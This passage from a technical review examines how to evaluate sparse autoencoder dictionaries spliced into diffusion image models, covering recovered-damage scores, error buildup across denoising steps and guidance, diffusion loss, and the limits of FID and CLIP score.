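*Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects* (2026) disturbed three image generators with wave patterns of different frequencies, at different stages of a 128-step run. It scaled all the disturbances to the same strength by a common measure, but they still affected the output unequally. Neither study disturbed activations inside the denoiser, but the direction of a disturbance probably matters there as well as at the output.

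The choice of random error matters too. Vectors drawn independently at each position resemble fine noise, which later layers may be good at removing. But a dictionary's errors are probably similar across neighbouring patches of, say, the same sky. A fairer test might take the dictionary's errors from a different image, keep their positions, and rescale them to the right length.

In models with many steps, one can also replace an activation with a prediction from an earlier step. Yeung and colleagues found that a linear prediction from the true activation ten steps earlier, which used no dictionary features, explained 67 per cent of the variance in Stable Diffusion's later activations. If splicing in such a prediction preserved the image as well as splicing in an SAE's reconstruction, the SAE's score would not be very impressive.

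### The share of damage recovered

Researchers can combine splicing and ablation into one number:

share recovered = 1 − (LPIPS after splicing / LPIPS after ablation)

The score is 100 per cent if splicing leaves the image unchanged, and zero if it does as much damage as ablation. This can reverse a ranking. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | LPIPS after zero ablation | LPIPS after splicing | Share recovered |
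| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block A | 0.60 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Block B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 20% |

Splicing in reconstructions changes the image more in block A, but block A's dictionary preserves much more of what the block does. Block B hardly affects the image, so even a poor dictionary there gets a low LPIPS.

The result depends heavily on the type of ablation. If mean ablation of block A gave an LPIPS of 0.30, the same dictionary would recover only 20 per cent of that damage. LPIPS also levels off once two images have little in common, so it may understate the damage from a very harmful ablation.

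For measures that aren't zero in the untouched model, such as a loss, the formula becomes

share recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − untouched loss)

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports results for TopK SAEs on eleven layers of CLIP, the kind of image-text model behind the CLIP score. The SAEs, each with 64 active features, explained 68 to 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, but all of them recovered 100 per cent of the loss.

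The test behind that high recovered share was too easy to separate good dictionaries from bad ones. The untouched model's loss was 6.762, and zero ablation raised it only to 6.908, which is the natural logarithm of 1,000 and the loss from giving 1,000 options equal probability. So the untouched model was barely better than guessing by this measure, probably because the calculation compressed CLIP's scores into a narrow range. A recovered share is much more informative when reported with the losses used to calculate it.

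### Baselines in diffusion models

Numbers for these baselines are hard to find for diffusion models. Surkov and colleagues switched off cross-attention blocks one at a time, but they show the results as pictures for five prompts and don't report distances. Cywiński and Deja also use example pictures to show what their chosen blocks do. The pictures show that a block matters, but they don't provide the denominator needed to calculate a recovered share.

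In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a much larger splicing test on the fast version of FLUX.1. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the output from that same output. They trained 32 transcoders to replace MLPs (layers that process each position separately), one for the image and one for the text in each of 16 blocks. Then they replaced all 32 MLPs at once and generated images from 512 prompts, using four steps per image.

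The final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the originals. For two vectors of equal length, that is a squared error of about 43 per cent of the squared length (2 × (1 − 0.784) ≈ 0.43). Yet in the examples Mazur and colleagues show, the images kept their composition and the placement of objects, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

This is encouraging for such a drastic replacement. But the results don't include the similarity after ablating the same 32 MLPs, or the similarity between latents of unrelated images. FLUX.1 has many other layers, including 38 later blocks that Mazur and colleagues left unchanged, and these may preserve much of the image regardless of what the 32 MLPs output.

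### How to steer without the reconstruction error

Most researchers who steer with dictionaries keep the reconstruction error out of their edits. Suppose an edit changes the coefficients from s to s̃. Decoding the new coefficients gives

Ds̃ + b = h′ + D(s̃ − s)

This contains the reconstruction h′, so the image would change even if s̃ were equal to s. Adding the error term e = h − h′ gives

Ds̃ + b + e = h + D(s̃ − s)

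Keeping the error term gives the real activation plus the intended change. This is the same as adding directions to the real activation, as long as the coefficients change by the same amount.

In the toy example from the first section, h is (4, 5.5), the active feature is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8), and the error term is (−0.24, 0.18). Removing the feature and decoding gives (1, 1). Adding the error term gives (0.76, 1.18), the same result as subtracting 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) from h.

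Surkov and colleagues usually add directions to the block's real update. To see what a feature does alone, they instead run the model on an empty prompt and replace the block's whole update with a single direction, which discards everything else in the update, including the error term.

Tinaz and colleagues wanted to confine an object to one part of the image. In principle, this means setting the object's features to a high value inside the region and to zero outside it. They add the features' directions to the real update inside the region and subtract them outside, rather than decoding the edited coefficients. The two edits aren't quite equivalent, although they present them as such. Setting a coefficient to exactly zero requires subtracting the direction multiplied by the current coefficient. Their formula subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on that coefficient, so it can leave some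 of the feature behind or push its coefficient below zero.

SAeUron, by Cywiński and Deja, runs the encoder and decoder during image generation. When a selected feature is more active than its average, SAeUron multiplies its coefficient by a negative number. It then decodes all the coefficients and keeps the error term.

When Mazur and colleagues scale a feature, they instead have the transcoder compute the output of the whole MLP that contains it, so the reconstruction error enters the image. A good control would be to run the transcoder without scaling anything. They did something similar in an experiment on removing reflections, where they scaled unrelated features and an annotator judged every image unchanged. This suggests that the error from replacing one MLP is hard to see, at least for those prompts.

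### Does splicing matter for steering?

If the error term cancels out, a splicing score is a poor guide to the side effects of steering, which can be large for other reasons. Xu and colleagues also add directions to the real activation, so reconstruction error does not affect their edits. They measure side effects using LPIPS outside the region they want to edit. When they tried to make a dress red in one example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change outside the dress without improving the match with "red dress".

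Splicing is more relevant when the goal is to remove a concept. If part of that concept is in the error term, any method that keeps the error term will pass that part on to the next block. For example, if splicing turns a tabby cat into a plain grey one, the dictionary has probably failed to represent the stripes, and someone who switches off its cat features might find that stripes still appear.

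SAeUron's strong results on removing styles and objects suggest that any trace of these concepts in its error terms was not a serious problem in its tests. The error terms may have contained little of the concepts, or pushing the coefficients below zero may have made up for what the features missed. Replacing the activations with SAeUron's reconstructions, without adding back the error term or removing any concept, would help to distinguish these explanations. If a style survives the replacement intact, the features must represent most of it.

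Splicing also matters when explaining how a model produced an image. Mazur and colleagues trace which earlier features caused a given feature to fire, and they add the error terms back to keep the model's computation exact. In their simplified diagrams for image features, earlier features account for 46 per cent of the total contribution. Another 30 per cent comes from error terms, including some that arise from simplifying the diagram, and this share remains unexplained.

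## How do reconstruction errors build up over many denoising steps?

The splicing results for SDXL Turbo in the previous section came from single-step images, so the dictionary received only undisturbed input. In a 50-step run, only the first step has undisturbed input. At every later step, the denoiser receives a latent changed by earlier splicing errors.

### From one step to the next

DDIM, a widely used sampling rule, makes the process easy to follow. At noise level t, it computes the current guess at the clean picture, x̂ = (zₜ − σₜε̂)/αₜ. It then mixes that guess with the predicted noise in the proportions for the next, lower noise level s:

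zₛ = αₛx̂ + σₛε̂

Suppose αₜ = 0.6, σₜ = 0.8, αₛ = 0.8 and σₛ = 0.6. If splicing raises one entry of the noise prediction by 0.1, the corresponding entry falls by 0.133 in x̂ and by 0.047 in the next latent.

The next prediction then differs from the untouched model's for two reasons. Let z be the untouched model's latent, z′ the altered one, and ε̂′ the spliced denoiser:

ε̂′(z′) − ε̂(z) = [ε̂′(z′) − ε̂(z′)] + [ε̂(z′) − ε̂(z)]

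The first bracket is the new error from splicing at this step. The second is how the unmodified denoiser would respond to the altered latent.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each step multiplies the existing difference by g and adds a new error of size d. After 50 steps, the difference is about 10d if g = 0.9, 50d if g = 1, and 209d if g = 1.05. These totals assume that every new error points the same way. If g = 1 and the errors point in unrelated directions, the typical total is about 7d, so a dictionary that produces the same error at every step causes a larger total difference than one whose errors vary in direction.

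In a real model, g depends on the step and the direction of the error. Denoisers can remove some disturbances, such as the fine checkerboard pattern in the previous section. But a small early change in where a dog's head will go could grow as later steps draw the rest of the dog around it.

The dictionary may also become less accurate, because SAEs learn from the untouched model's activations and an altered latent may produce activations unlike any in the training data. One can check by computing EV at each step on both the untouched run's activations and the spliced run's own. If the second score is well below the first, the spliced run's activations have probably drifted from those the dictionary learned to reconstruct.

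### Guidance can multiply the error

With guidance, splicing can disturb both predictions at each step. Call the resulting errors in the noise predictions e_c for the pass with the prompt and e_u for the pass without it. The guidance formula combines them in the same way as the predictions:

error in guided prediction = w · e_c + (1 − w) · e_u

Here is the result for w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion:

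| Errors in the two passes | Error in guided prediction | Squared error, relative to d² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d in both | 7.5d − 6.5d = d | 1 |
| d with the prompt, none without | 7.5d | 56.25 |
| None with the prompt, d without | −6.5d | 42.25 |
| Unrelated errors of typical size d | about 9.9d | 98.5 |

The errors have to be very similar to cancel. If they have the same typical size and a correlation of r, the squared error is 98.5 − 97.5r times that of one pass. Even at r = 0.9, it is 10.75 times as large.

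This could make the choice of dictionary important, because a single SAE used in both passes might make more similar mistakes across them than two separately trained SAEs would. It also means that splicing only the prompted pass can change the image more than splicing both.

For the separate SAEs that Tinaz and colleagues trained on the two passes of Stable Diffusion 1.4, EV differs most at the first step. With k = 20, the scores were:

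| Block | First step, with / without prompt | Middle step, with / without prompt | Last step, with / without prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Down | 60.5% / 66.9% | 45.1% / 44.5% | 44.8% / 44.6% |
| Middle | 63.3% / 72.6% | 57.0% / 57.0% | 57.3% / 57.6% |
| Up | 65.3% / 77.7% | 52.9% / 53.3% | 52.5% / 52.5% |

At the first step, the prompted pass has the lower explained variance, and guidance gives it the larger weight. Its explained variance is probably lower because the input is almost pure noise and the activations also vary with the prompt. At later steps the scores are nearly equal, but the errors may not cancel, because two dictionaries can miss the same share of the variance in different directions.

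### TIDE's reconstructions on PixArt

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained dictionaries for the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer. Each layer has one dictionary for all noise levels. To handle the differences between levels, TIDE adjusts the activations before encoding them:

adjusted activation = activation × (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

The scale and shift depend on the noise level t. To collect training data, Huang and colleagues added noise to 80,000 captioned web images, ran the denoiser on each one, and recorded the activations. TIDE learned from noisy versions of existing images, not from latents that PixArt produces while generating, so its training activations may differ from those during generation even before any splicing.

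They compared TIDE with a standard SAE, training each on either all image positions or a random sixteenth of them. These are averages over the 28 layers, with 5 per cent of features active:

| Dictionary | MSE, training / validation | Cosine similarity, training / validation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard SAE | 0.0033 / 0.0123 | 0.968 / 0.935 |
| Standard SAE, sampled positions | 0.0025 / 0.0126 | 0.970 / 0.962 |
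| TIDE | 0.0031 / 0.0102 | 0.970 / 0.944 |
| TIDE, sampled positions | 0.0025 / 0.0102 | 0.972 / 0.964 |

Adjusting for the noise level cut validation MSE by 17 to 19 per cent. But validation MSE was still four times the training MSE for the version of TIDE with sampled positions. The study's main reported figures, an MSE on the order of 0.001 and a cosine similarity of 0.97, are closer to the training results.

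*TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports that the validation set was 500 image-caption pairs from the same collection. It calls these pairs out-of-distribution because training did not use them, but they are ordinary held-out data, and none has been through a spliced denoiser. If new images from the same source raise the error this much, latents altered by a spliced denoiser could raise it further.

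Huang and colleagues then replaced PixArt's activations with the reconstructions and measured the diffusion loss. With 73,728 features, the loss was comparable to the untouched model's and lower than with SAEs that used other activation functions. They don't say how many of the 28 layers they replaced at once, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was.

### What the diffusion loss measures

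Many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same noisy input z. An ideal denoiser predicts the average of all the possible noise patterns, weighted by their probability. Call this prediction ε*, and suppose that splicing shifts it by δ. The squared error becomes

‖ε − (ε* + δ)‖² = ‖ε − ε*‖² + ‖δ‖² − 2(ε − ε*) · δ

Once we fix the input, prompt and noise level, δ is also fixed. The remaining error ε − ε* averages to zero, because ε* is by definition the average of ε for that input. The last term therefore averages to zero too, which leaves

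rise in loss = mean of ‖δ‖²

Suppose the noise in one entry is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The ideal prediction is 0.5, with an average loss of 0.09. If splicing shifts the prediction to 0.6, the loss is 0.16 in one case and 0.04 in the other, an average of 0.10. The average loss rises by 0.01, which is the square of the 0.1 shift.

Unlike MSE, the loss gives more weight to errors in directions the denoiser is sensitive to, so TIDE's lower loss is better evidence of a useful dictionary than its lower MSE.

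A real denoiser's prediction differs from the ideal prediction ε* by some error b. If splicing changes the prediction by δ, the loss rises by the mean of ‖δ‖² + 2b · δ. Splicing can therefore change the prediction and still lower the loss, if it corrects some of the denoiser's mistakes.

### Why a small rise in loss can be misleading

The term ‖ε − ε*‖² is unavoidable, since no denoiser can predict the added noise exactly. If this term averages 0.25 per entry and splicing adds 0.0025, the loss rises by only 1 per cent, which would be hard to see on a graph. But if the error occurs only in the prompted pass, guidance with w = 7.5 multiplies the squared error by 7.5² = 56.25, raising it to about 0.14, more than half of the unavoidable loss.

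An average over noise levels can also hide where the damage occurs. A shift of δ in the noise prediction moves the estimate of the clean image, x̂, by σ/α times as much. This multiplier is about 10 early in denoising, if α = 0.1 and σ = 0.995, and about 0.1 near the end, if those values are swapped. The same rise in loss can therefore correspond to a shift in x̂ that is about 100 times as large early on as near the end. The difference in the finished image may be much smaller, because later steps can revise an early estimate.

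Measuring the shift directly would be more informative. One can run the spliced and untouched denoisers on the same noisy images and average ‖δ‖² separately for each noise level, which removes the unavoidable term. Dividing this average by the same average for mean ablation would show how much of the block's effect the dictionary has lost.

Even this would not establish image quality. Like the diffusion loss, it covers only single steps, and it also leaves out guidance unless one combines the two passes. We also can't tell from the size of a shift whether the image gets worse or just changes. Huang and colleagues added FID scores for finished images in the 2026 version of their paper.

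### Single steps and whole trajectories

Yeung and colleagues studied how errors accumulate in the reconstructions themselves. Their method, ReSAE, gives each image position one set of coefficients for the whole denoising process. They recorded a block's update at six points in a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A linear model predicts each later update from the one before it. ReSAE encodes the first update and the five residuals, which are the parts the linear model misses. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE on the six updates joined together. Both use an average of 50 active features per position for the whole trajectory.

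To see how encoding residuals reweights the errors, suppose an activation has one entry, and the linear model predicts that the second value will be 0.8 times the first. Leaving normalisation aside, here are two possible pairs of errors:

| Errors at the two steps | Ordinary squared error | ReSAE's squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0.8 | 1 + 0.8² = 1.64 | 1 + (0.8 − 0.8)² = 1 |
| 1 and −0.8 | 1 + 0.8² = 1.64 | 1 + (−0.8 − 0.8)² = 3.56 |

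ReSAE's training puts little weight on errors that persist across steps and more on errors that change. This helps to identify when new content enters the image, but it isn't obviously good for splicing, because errors that point the same way at every step are the most likely to add up.

Overall, as an earlier section reported, each SAE did better on the error it was trained to minimise. The scores at each recorded point show where the differences come from:

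| Recorded point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw activations, ReSAE | 51% | 46% | 46% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Raw activations, ordinary SAE | 54% | 53% | 59% | 62% | 62% | 57% |
| Residuals, ReSAE | – | 31% | 28% | 27% | 27% | 25% |
| Residuals, ordinary SAE | – | 25% | 18% | 10% | 4% | 3% |

At the last point, the ordinary SAE explained 57 per cent of the raw variance but only 3 per cent of the variance that the linear model could not predict. It scored well mainly by reconstructing content that was already there.

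These figures come from rebuilding the whole trajectory using only the coefficients. For ReSAE, this means decoding the first activation, using the linear model to predict the next, adding the decoded residual, and repeating. Any error carries forward:

new error = W × previous error + error in the decoded residual

Yeung and colleagues also tested single steps, using the real previous activation instead of the rebuilt one. The linear model alone explained 67 per cent of the variance. Adding the ordinary SAE's residual raised this to 72 per cent, and adding ReSAE's raised it to 76 per cent. ReSAE is therefore better than the ordinary SAE when each step starts from the real activation, but worse when its own errors accumulate.

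Neither test reruns the denoiser on altered latents. The appendices include image-level tests, but these involve steering and prompt changes rather than splicing in full reconstructions. In the steering test, Yeung and colleagues moved images towards a new prompt and compared methods at the same LPIPS distance from the original. At an LPIPS of 0.25, the gain in CLIP similarity to the new prompt was 0.337 for ReSAE, 0.330 for the ordinary SAE, and 0.319 for a method with no dictionary. The 95 per cent interval for ReSAE ran from 0.195 to 0.489, so the test could not distinguish the three methods.

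### Using a one-step dictionary for later steps

Surkov and colleagues trained their one-step SAEs only on activations from pure-noise inputs. They then measured EV at every step of SDXL Turbo's four-step process and of a 20-step process in SDXL, the slower model Turbo was made from. EV stayed high throughout, even in SDXL, which the SAEs were not trained on. The coefficients also settled quickly and stayed similar from one step to the next.

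This is good evidence that activations from later steps don't by themselves make a one-step dictionary fail. It doesn't show that the dictionary would still work as its own errors accumulate, because the activations came from ordinary generation. These SAEs also had k = 160, eight times the highest k in the splicing test, so the result may not hold for much sparser SAEs.

EV can also stay high at every step while the features change meaning. *TA-SAE* (2026), a study of FLUX.1-dev, describes features that still reconstruct well but come to represent something else, and concepts that move from one feature to another. To reduce this, it learns how persistent each feature should be and penalises changes in persistent features between neighbouring steps. Changes in meaning are a problem for someone who strengthens a "hat" feature throughout a run, because the feature has to represent hats at every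 step. They do no harm if the only aim is to preserve the image.

### When layout, style and texture settle

Tinaz and colleagues steered features in Stable Diffusion 1.4's middle block during the first 40 per cent of denoising, the next 40 per cent, or the last 20 per cent. In one experiment, they tried to confine an object to a chosen quarter of the image. In another, they applied features for a cartoon look, a beach scene and a painting to images from 1,000 prompts, and counted an edit as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the intended concept.

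| Stage | Object in chosen quarter | Successful style edits | LPIPS after style edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

An object placed at random would land in the correct quarter of the picture 25 per cent of the time. Early style edits mostly rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style. Middle edits changed the style and kept the layout, while final edits changed little beyond fine texture.

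Timing may not explain the whole drop in the layout result from 80 to 35 per cent, because the strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage and 400 in the middle one. The settings for style edits were much closer (8, 10 and 10), and the early edits changed the image most despite having the lowest setting.

Layout also begins to form very early. Tinaz and colleagues used features from the first step alone to roughly predict where objects would appear. The average overlap between predicted and actual regions was 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. At that step, the model's estimate of the clean image contained nothing recognisable.

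Yeung and colleagues found a similar decline when they changed the prompt partway through a 50-step run and measured LPIPS in the region that the new prompt should alter. The 90th percentile of LPIPS was 0.63 for a change at step 9, 0.40 at step 19, 0.15 at step 29 and 0.04 at step 39. Even among the images that changed most, switching prompts with about ten steps left had almost no effect.

The timing also differs between blocks. When Surkov and colleagues applied features during different parts of a 25-step run, those in up.0.1, the block associated with colour and texture, began to work later than those in down.2.1, the composition block.

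### Which steps should a splicing test cover?

Splicing errors in early steps probably affect layout, while those in late steps mostly affect texture. A test limited to the last ten steps could therefore make a poor dictionary look excellent. A test limited to the first step would miss many errors in style and any buildup of error over later steps.

For a 50-step model, a reasonable test would generate each image with the dictionary spliced in at:

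- every step
- only the first step
- only the first 20 steps
- only the next 20
- only the last 10.

The every-step run should splice both guidance passes at the model's usual setting, since that is closest to normal use. A second run that splices only the prompted pass would show how much the errors in the two passes cancel. If splicing every step changes the image far more than splicing any one stage, accumulated error is a likely cause. If splicing the first 20 steps does nearly as much damage as splicing all 50, the priority should be to make the dictionary more accurate at those 20 steps.

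Each stage of denoising needs its own ablation baseline, because even switching off the block may have little effect in the last ten steps. With a four-step model, it is practical to splice the reconstruction into each step separately as well as into all four together.

EV checks could be less frequent later in the run, because Yeung and colleagues found that activations after the first 10 to 15 steps were very similar and differed mainly in scale.

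With 100 prompts, the full test's five spliced runs and one untouched run take 60,000 passes through the denoiser (6 × 100 × 50 × 2), or fewer if some runs share their unspliced early steps. Comparing predictions on 100 noisy images at ten noise levels takes only 2,000 passes without guidance. Researchers could use that comparison to narrow down the candidate dictionaries, then run the full test on the best few.

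## What do FID and CLIP score show, and what do they miss?

FID and CLIP score evaluate finished images, whose quality the single-step tests in the previous section can't measure. Unlike LPIPS, neither requires a spliced image to resemble one particular original.

### How FID works

Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance in 2017 to evaluate an older kind of image generator. It compares two sets of images:

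1. Pass every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and record 2,048 numbers from near its end.
2. For each set, compute the average vector m and the covariance matrix C, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together.
3. Compute the distance between two Gaussian distributions with those averages and covariances:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

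Identical sets score 0, and higher scores mean a bigger difference. With only one number per image, the formula reduces to

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (sd₁ − sd₂)²

where sd is the standard deviation. If the first set has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second has 6 and 1.5, FID is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25.

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that FID is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two Gaussians. This is the lowest average squared distance possible when pairing points from one Gaussian with points from the other.

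FID has no natural unit. Doubling all the features would quadruple it, so scores from different feature networks are not comparable.

### Real photographs or the model's own images?

The result also depends on the reference set. Real photographs test absolute quality, while the untouched model's own images test preservation.

Splicing can change a model's images without changing their FID against photographs. Suppose that, on a one-number scale, photographs average 0, the untouched model's images average 2, and the spliced model's images average −2, all with the same standard deviation. Both sets of generated images have an FID of 4 against the photographs, but the FID between the two generated sets is 16.

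Splicing the dictionary into the model can even improve FID against photographs, if it makes the generated images more like them. That improvement isn't evidence that the dictionary preserves what the model does.

An FID measured against photographs should be reported alongside the untouched model's FID against the same photographs. If FID instead compares images made with and without the dictionary spliced in, one useful baseline is the FID between two sets of images that the untouched model makes from the same prompts with different seeds. If splicing raises FID no more than changing the seed does, it has probably left the overall distribution of images intact.

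### Why 100 prompts are too few

The Inception features of 100 images can vary around their average in at most 99 independent directions, while the feature space has 2,048 dimensions. Even if the images come from exactly the same distribution as a very large reference set, FID will be at least the reference set's total variance in the directions in which the 100 images don't vary.

In the extreme case where all 2,048 features are independent with variance 1, a perfect generator would get an FID of at least 1,949 from 100 images. Real features vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the actual bias is much smaller, but still too large to ignore. Researchers commonly use 10,000 to 50,000 images.

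Using the same number of images for every model doesn't fully remove FID's sample-size bias, because the bias also depends on the model. Chong and Forsyth (2020) proposed computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample, since the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of images. For example, scores of 30 with 5,000 images and 26 with 10,000 imply a limit of about 22.

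If FID is measured against the untouched model's images for the same prompts and seeds, it is zero at any sample size when splicing changes nothing. If splicing does change the images, 100 of them are still too few to estimate how far the distribution has moved.

For a small set of images, the average squared difference in Inception features between each spliced image and its original is a better measure than FID. FID cannot exceed this average, because it uses the pairing with the smallest average squared difference. Surkov and colleagues used 100 prompts, which is a reasonable number for paired measures such as LPIPS but too few for a reliable FID.

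### How CLIP score works

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Hessel and colleagues proposed CLIP score in 2021 to evaluate image captions. For generated images, the score is based on the cosine similarity between the vectors of the image and its prompt.

Papers report CLIP score on different scales. Hessel and colleagues multiply the cosine similarity by 2.5 and set negative values to zero, while others report the cosine itself or multiply it by 100. A cosine of 0.29 can therefore appear as 0.725, 0.29 or 29. Scores also vary between versions of CLIP.

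CLIP score needs fewer images than FID because it is a simple average. In a splicing test, one can subtract the untouched image's score from the spliced image's score for each prompt, then average the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points on the 100-point scale, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.2.

It also helps to know what CLIP scores good and bad matches get. Cywiński and Deja tested whether adversarial prompts could bring back objects that SAeUron had removed. The average CLIP score between the images and the removed object's name rose only from 0.2329 to 0.2403 after attacks that had fooled a classifier. They conclude that the objects were still absent, and their example images support this. But the comparison includes no score for images that do contain the objects, so it is hard to tell how small a rise of 0.0074 is.

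### Three imagined splices

Three hypothetical dictionaries each alter a large set of images. The first replaces each dog with another equally convincing dog and keeps the same mix of breeds. The second leaves every image intact but pairs it with the wrong prompt. The third blurs every image slightly.

Here is how the measures would respond, with the untouched model's images as the reference for FID and LPIPS:

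| Splice | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different dogs | Close to zero | About the same | Moderate or high |
| Shuffled images | Exactly zero | Much lower | Very high |
| Slight blur | Higher | About the same | Low, but above zero |

FID does not detect the shuffle because it compares the two sets of images without considering which image belongs to which prompt. CLIP score detects the shuffle if the prompts describe different things. It misses the change of dogs because both dogs fit the text, and probably misses the blur because a blurred dog is still recognisable as a dog.

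FID and LPIPS can rank the splices in opposite orders. Suppose four images have feature values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If splicing changes them to 2, 1, 4 and 3, the average squared change, a simple stand-in for LPIPS, is 1, but FID is zero because the set of values is the same. If splicing instead lowers every value by 0.5, the average squared change and FID are both 0.25. Changes in different directions can cancel out in FID, but a small shift in the same direction across all images still raises it.

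Which of the three measures to use depends on the purpose. LPIPS matters for explaining why the model drew this particular dog, since a dictionary that produces a different dog has missed something. Someone who only wants varied, realistic dogs may prefer the first splice to the third.

FID can also detect a loss of variety. If splicing turned every dog into a Labrador, FID would rise because the images would show fewer breeds. The CLIP score for "a dog" might not fall, and LPIPS might be no higher than for the first splice.

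### Where FID falls short

Inception was trained to classify photographs, so its features may not suit paintings, diagrams or faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2023) showed that a generator can lower its FID without making better images, by more closely matching the mix of Inception's object categories in the reference images.

The features also capture composition and fine detail poorly. Each of the 2,048 numbers is an average over an 8×8 grid of positions, so moving a dog from the left of the picture to the right may change them very little. Standard FID code also shrinks images to 299×299 pixels, which cuts the width and height of a 1,024×1,024 image by more than two-thirds and could hide a slight blur.

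Another problem is that FID assumes features follow a Gaussian distribution, so it compares only their averages and covariances. Suppose half the images in one set have a feature value of −1 and half have 1, so the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A second set whose values follow a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would have an FID of zero against the first, although the values in the two sets are distributed quite differently.

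Stein and colleagues (2023) compared automatic measures with human judgements and recommended computing FID with features from DINOv2 instead of Inception. DINOv2 was trained on images without category labels, so the score no longer depends on Inception's categories, but it still assumes the features are Gaussian and needs a large sample.

In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana and colleagues replace both the features and the formula. Their measure, CMMD, uses CLIP's image features and a kernel k, a function that is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones:

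MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are images from the first set, and y and y′ are images from the second. If the two sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across sets as within them, and the result is zero on average. This formula can distinguish the two sets in the −1 and 1 example. It also works with fewer images, but it can't detect differences that CLIP's features don't capture.

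FID is still common. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports it for SAE-based concept removal, probably because the results used for comparison also report it.

### Where CLIP score falls short

CLIP is good at recognising which things are in a picture but much worse at recognising how they relate to each other. It may give similar scores to "a red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere", so a splice that swapped the colours could barely change the score. For edits to one part of an image, Xu and colleagues score the edited region separately, using a similar model called SigLIP 2.

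A high CLIP score doesn't mean that an edit preserved the rest of the image. When He et al. compared several methods for making faces smile, the method with the highest CLIP score (0.204) also had the lowest score for preserving the person's identity (0.193). Their own method scored 0.192 on CLIP and 0.566 on identity. They trained it with a CLIP-based loss, which gives it an advantage on CLIP score that is weak evidence of how people would judge the pictures.

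CLIP score can also rise while images get worse, as happens with very strong guidance.

Some researchers now use a model that reads images and text to look for specific faults. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2-VL-7B to flag faults such as grey patches, and compared its results with the judgements of 18 people on 150 images. Some images came from the untouched model, and others were made after removing a concept with SAEmnesia, which ties each concept to one feature. People found faults in 90.7 per cent of the SAEmnesia images and none of the untouched ones. Qwen flagged 39.5 and 10 per cent respectively, so it ranked the two sets in the same order as people did but showed a much smaller gap between them.

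### Few scores exist for plain reconstructions

The obvious test is to splice a dictionary into the model without editing any features, then compare FID and CLIP score with the untouched model's. Published results of this kind are rare. The 2026 version of *TIDE* includes the FID scores mentioned in the previous section. In the 2025 version, Huang and colleagues inferred from MSE and cosine similarity that reconstructions had minimal impact on image quality.

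These are the nearest results from three other studies:

| | Surkov and colleagues | He and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | SDXL Turbo | Diffusion model for faces | Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned |
| Layer | Four blocks, one at a time | U-Net bottleneck | Probably up.1.1 |
| Sparsity | k = 10 in their first working SAEs | L1 penalty | k = 32 |
| Sample | 100 prompts | 32 images per attribute | Not stated |
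| FID | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| CLIP score | Not reported | 0.112 to 0.143 | 29.16 and 29.32 |
| Plain reconstruction? | Yes | Also includes inversion error | Unclear |

He et al. regenerated real photographs without editing them. To find the noise that would produce each photograph, they used DDIM inversion, which runs the sampling process backwards. Inversion is imperfect, so the result doesn't test the dictionary alone. The CLIP scores also seem to measure how well the images match attributes such as "blond hair" before any edit has added them, so a low score isn't evidence that the dictionary damaged the image.

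Their LPIPS scores show why a run without edits is useful. Photographs regenerated without an edit had an LPIPS of 0.169 from the originals, and those edited to give people bigger noses had an LPIPS of 0.191. Without the first figure, readers could easily attribute the full 0.191 to the edit.

Kim and colleagues compared two SAEs. One had an EV of 82.8 per cent and a CLIP score of 29.16, and the other had an EV of 78.3 per cent and a CLIP score of 29.32, so the SAE with the worse reconstruction matched the text slightly better. They conclude that the loss of accuracy does not clearly harm the images, but they don't say whether the images came from plain reconstructions, and they don't give the unmodified model's CLIP score. CLIP score could also miss the fine detail that a less accurate dictionary might lose.

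Developers of image compressors already run the equivalent test. They encode images, decode the unchanged encodings, and report the FID between the originals and the results as "reconstruction FID". *One Layer Is Enough* (2025) reports 0.73 for the compressor used by Stable Diffusion, 0.28 for the newer VA-VAE, and 0.66 to 0.68 for its own. An SAE inside a denoiser would be harder to test because its errors can affect later denoising steps, but researchers could report the same kind of score.

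### FID after removing a concept

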